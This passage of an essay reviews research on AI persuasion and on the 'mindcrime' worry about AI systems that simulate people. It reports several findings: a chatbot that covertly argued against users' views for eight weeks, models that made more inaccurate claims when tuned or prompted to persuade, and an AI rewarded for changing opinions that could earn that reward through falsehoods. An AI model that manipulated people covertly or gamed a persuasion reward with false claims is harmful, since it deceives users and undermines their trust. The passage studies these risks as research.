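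These studies are consistent with the finding that base models predict people's choices in experiments fairly well before any training on such choices. But neither study removed anything from the training text. A more direct test would train two models on equal amounts of text, one without stories, conversations and other social material, and compare how well they do at science and at inferring what people think. If the filtered model did as well at science but much worse on questions about false beliefs, developers could leave out most knowledge of minds with little loss of scientific ability. If it learned to track beliefs from chemistry papers and instruction manuals, the toaster argument would be much stronger.

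### How models change people's beliefs

Persuasion is a convenient way to study what a mental-state goal requires, because researchers can ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. The answers are still self-reports, but people usually know whether they support a policy, and the results are available within minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, on a 0–100 scale, between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group.

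They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. A later manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the starting level for each:

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Reward model for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model for persuasion, developers' own assistants | 9.8 | 0.63 |
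| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The reward model is the clearest example of goal-specific knowledge in the table. The team trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. The conversations took about nine minutes each, or about 8,400 hours of people's time in total. The open models' persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points with each tenfold increase in computing, so the gain from using the reward model was equivalent to that from nearly 20 times as much pretraining.

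The same method added much less to assistants such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. One explanation is that these models had already learned most of what the reward model could add. Another, suggested by Hackenburg and colleagues, is that the assistants' candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. Either way, a one- or two-sentence instruction to use facts and evidence added about as much as the reward model did at its best.

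Information about the individual listener hardly made the models more persuasive. The models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender, politics and other details, but no version improved persuasion by more than one point. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found no evidence that tailored messages persuade people much more than a single generic message. Individual differences may still matter. A model can learn a lot about someone during the conversation, so a profile may add little.

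### Facts in place of psychology

The models' success seems to have depended more on knowledge of the subject than on knowledge of people. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted the models to use strategies from psychological theories of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens sympathetically. Both worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

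*Just the Facts* (2026) reports a similar result for belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade them, reduced their belief by an average of 11.6 points. This effect was not detectably different from that of an AI told to persuade.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that.

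The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their own earlier conversations. The debaters did not improve significantly. But when the team made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write 54. These limits cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore came largely from how much it could say in the time, rather than from a deeper understanding of the listener.

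This weakens part of the safety case for leaving out human models. Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that a system ignorant of psychology would be bad at manipulating people. But if a flood of relevant claims can change minds, a system that knew a lot about energy policy and little about people might still win arguments about the policy. It would need to write clearly and recognise what counts as a reason, which takes some knowledge of readers, but perhaps not much more than it takes to read a manual.

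The results also show how an easier goal can replace the intended one. A person who wants the public to understand an issue might reward a system for changing opinions, and the system could then earn that reward by making false claims. In the 2025 experiments, telling GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

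### Persuasion outside the experiment

Large immediate effects can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A system that learned only from answers given at the end of a conversation would learn little about which arguments have lasting effects.

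Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

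The covert effect may have been small more because the system had few chances to persuade than because it lacked knowledge. It had to wait for users to bring up economic policy, which few people often discuss with a chatbot. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the superhuman persuasion measured in studies has not appeared in the real world at all. This would be hard to establish, since a one-point shift in public opinion could have many causes.

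An agent with a goal about beliefs can therefore achieve much of it with a general model and a simple prompt, if people have agreed to the conversation. These experiments did little to solve the separate problems of getting people into the conversation and making the changes in their beliefs last. The success with beliefs also does not carry over easily to happiness. Giving someone facts is a natural way to change what they think about a tax, but a miserable person may already accept every fact that a chatbot could offer.

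### Models that might be people

Some writers object on moral grounds to AI knowing people too well. Bostrom coined the term "mindcrime" for harm that an AI does through its own thinking, for example by containing conscious beings that suffer. According to Arbital, this could happen by accident if an AI that needs very accurate predictions of people builds models so detailed that they are people themselves. The AI might also consider many possible versions of each person, so the number of victims could far exceed the number of people alive. This could be a moral disaster even if the models were not exact copies of anyone and did not have the same experiences as the people they represent.

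The worry assumes that running a suitable program is enough to produce a mind that can suffer, which many philosophers dispute. It also assumes that the best practical way to predict people involves that kind of program. Arbital points out that an efficient model might work with probabilities over many possible people without fully representing any one of them. A system may be able to predict grief without containing anything that grieves, just as a weather forecast can predict rain without producing it. The largest model in Rivière and colleagues' study predicted some of David's beliefs correctly but could not reliably tell that he was the one who had put the wine in the garage, which suggests that it was not simulating a person in detail. But a system could predict much better than that model did, and nobody knows how accurate a model can become before there is a serious question about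 whether it contains a mind that can suffer.

One proposed safeguard is a test that labels each program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The AI may run only programs with the first label. A test that approved nothing would be safe, so the hard part is approving programs that predict people well enough to be useful. Yudkowsky fears that an AI barred from using some models would turn to close substitutes, which might be conscious in a way the test missed.

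Christiano is less worried. In the discussion below the entry, he argues that an AI able to overpower people would surely understand them well enough to know that they object to simulated suffering. He thinks it could avoid the worst cases and ask about the doubtful ones. Yudkowsky replies that working out which computations are conscious may require detailed models of what people would say about the question, so the AI could cause the harm while trying to learn how to avoid it.

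If the worry is justified, it applies especially to goals about minds. A system that designs trains can manage with a rough idea of its passengers, but one that has to predict how each person will feel under many different plans has a reason to model people as closely as it can. If its reward counts only the happiness of people outside the computer, it also has no reason to treat the simulated people well.
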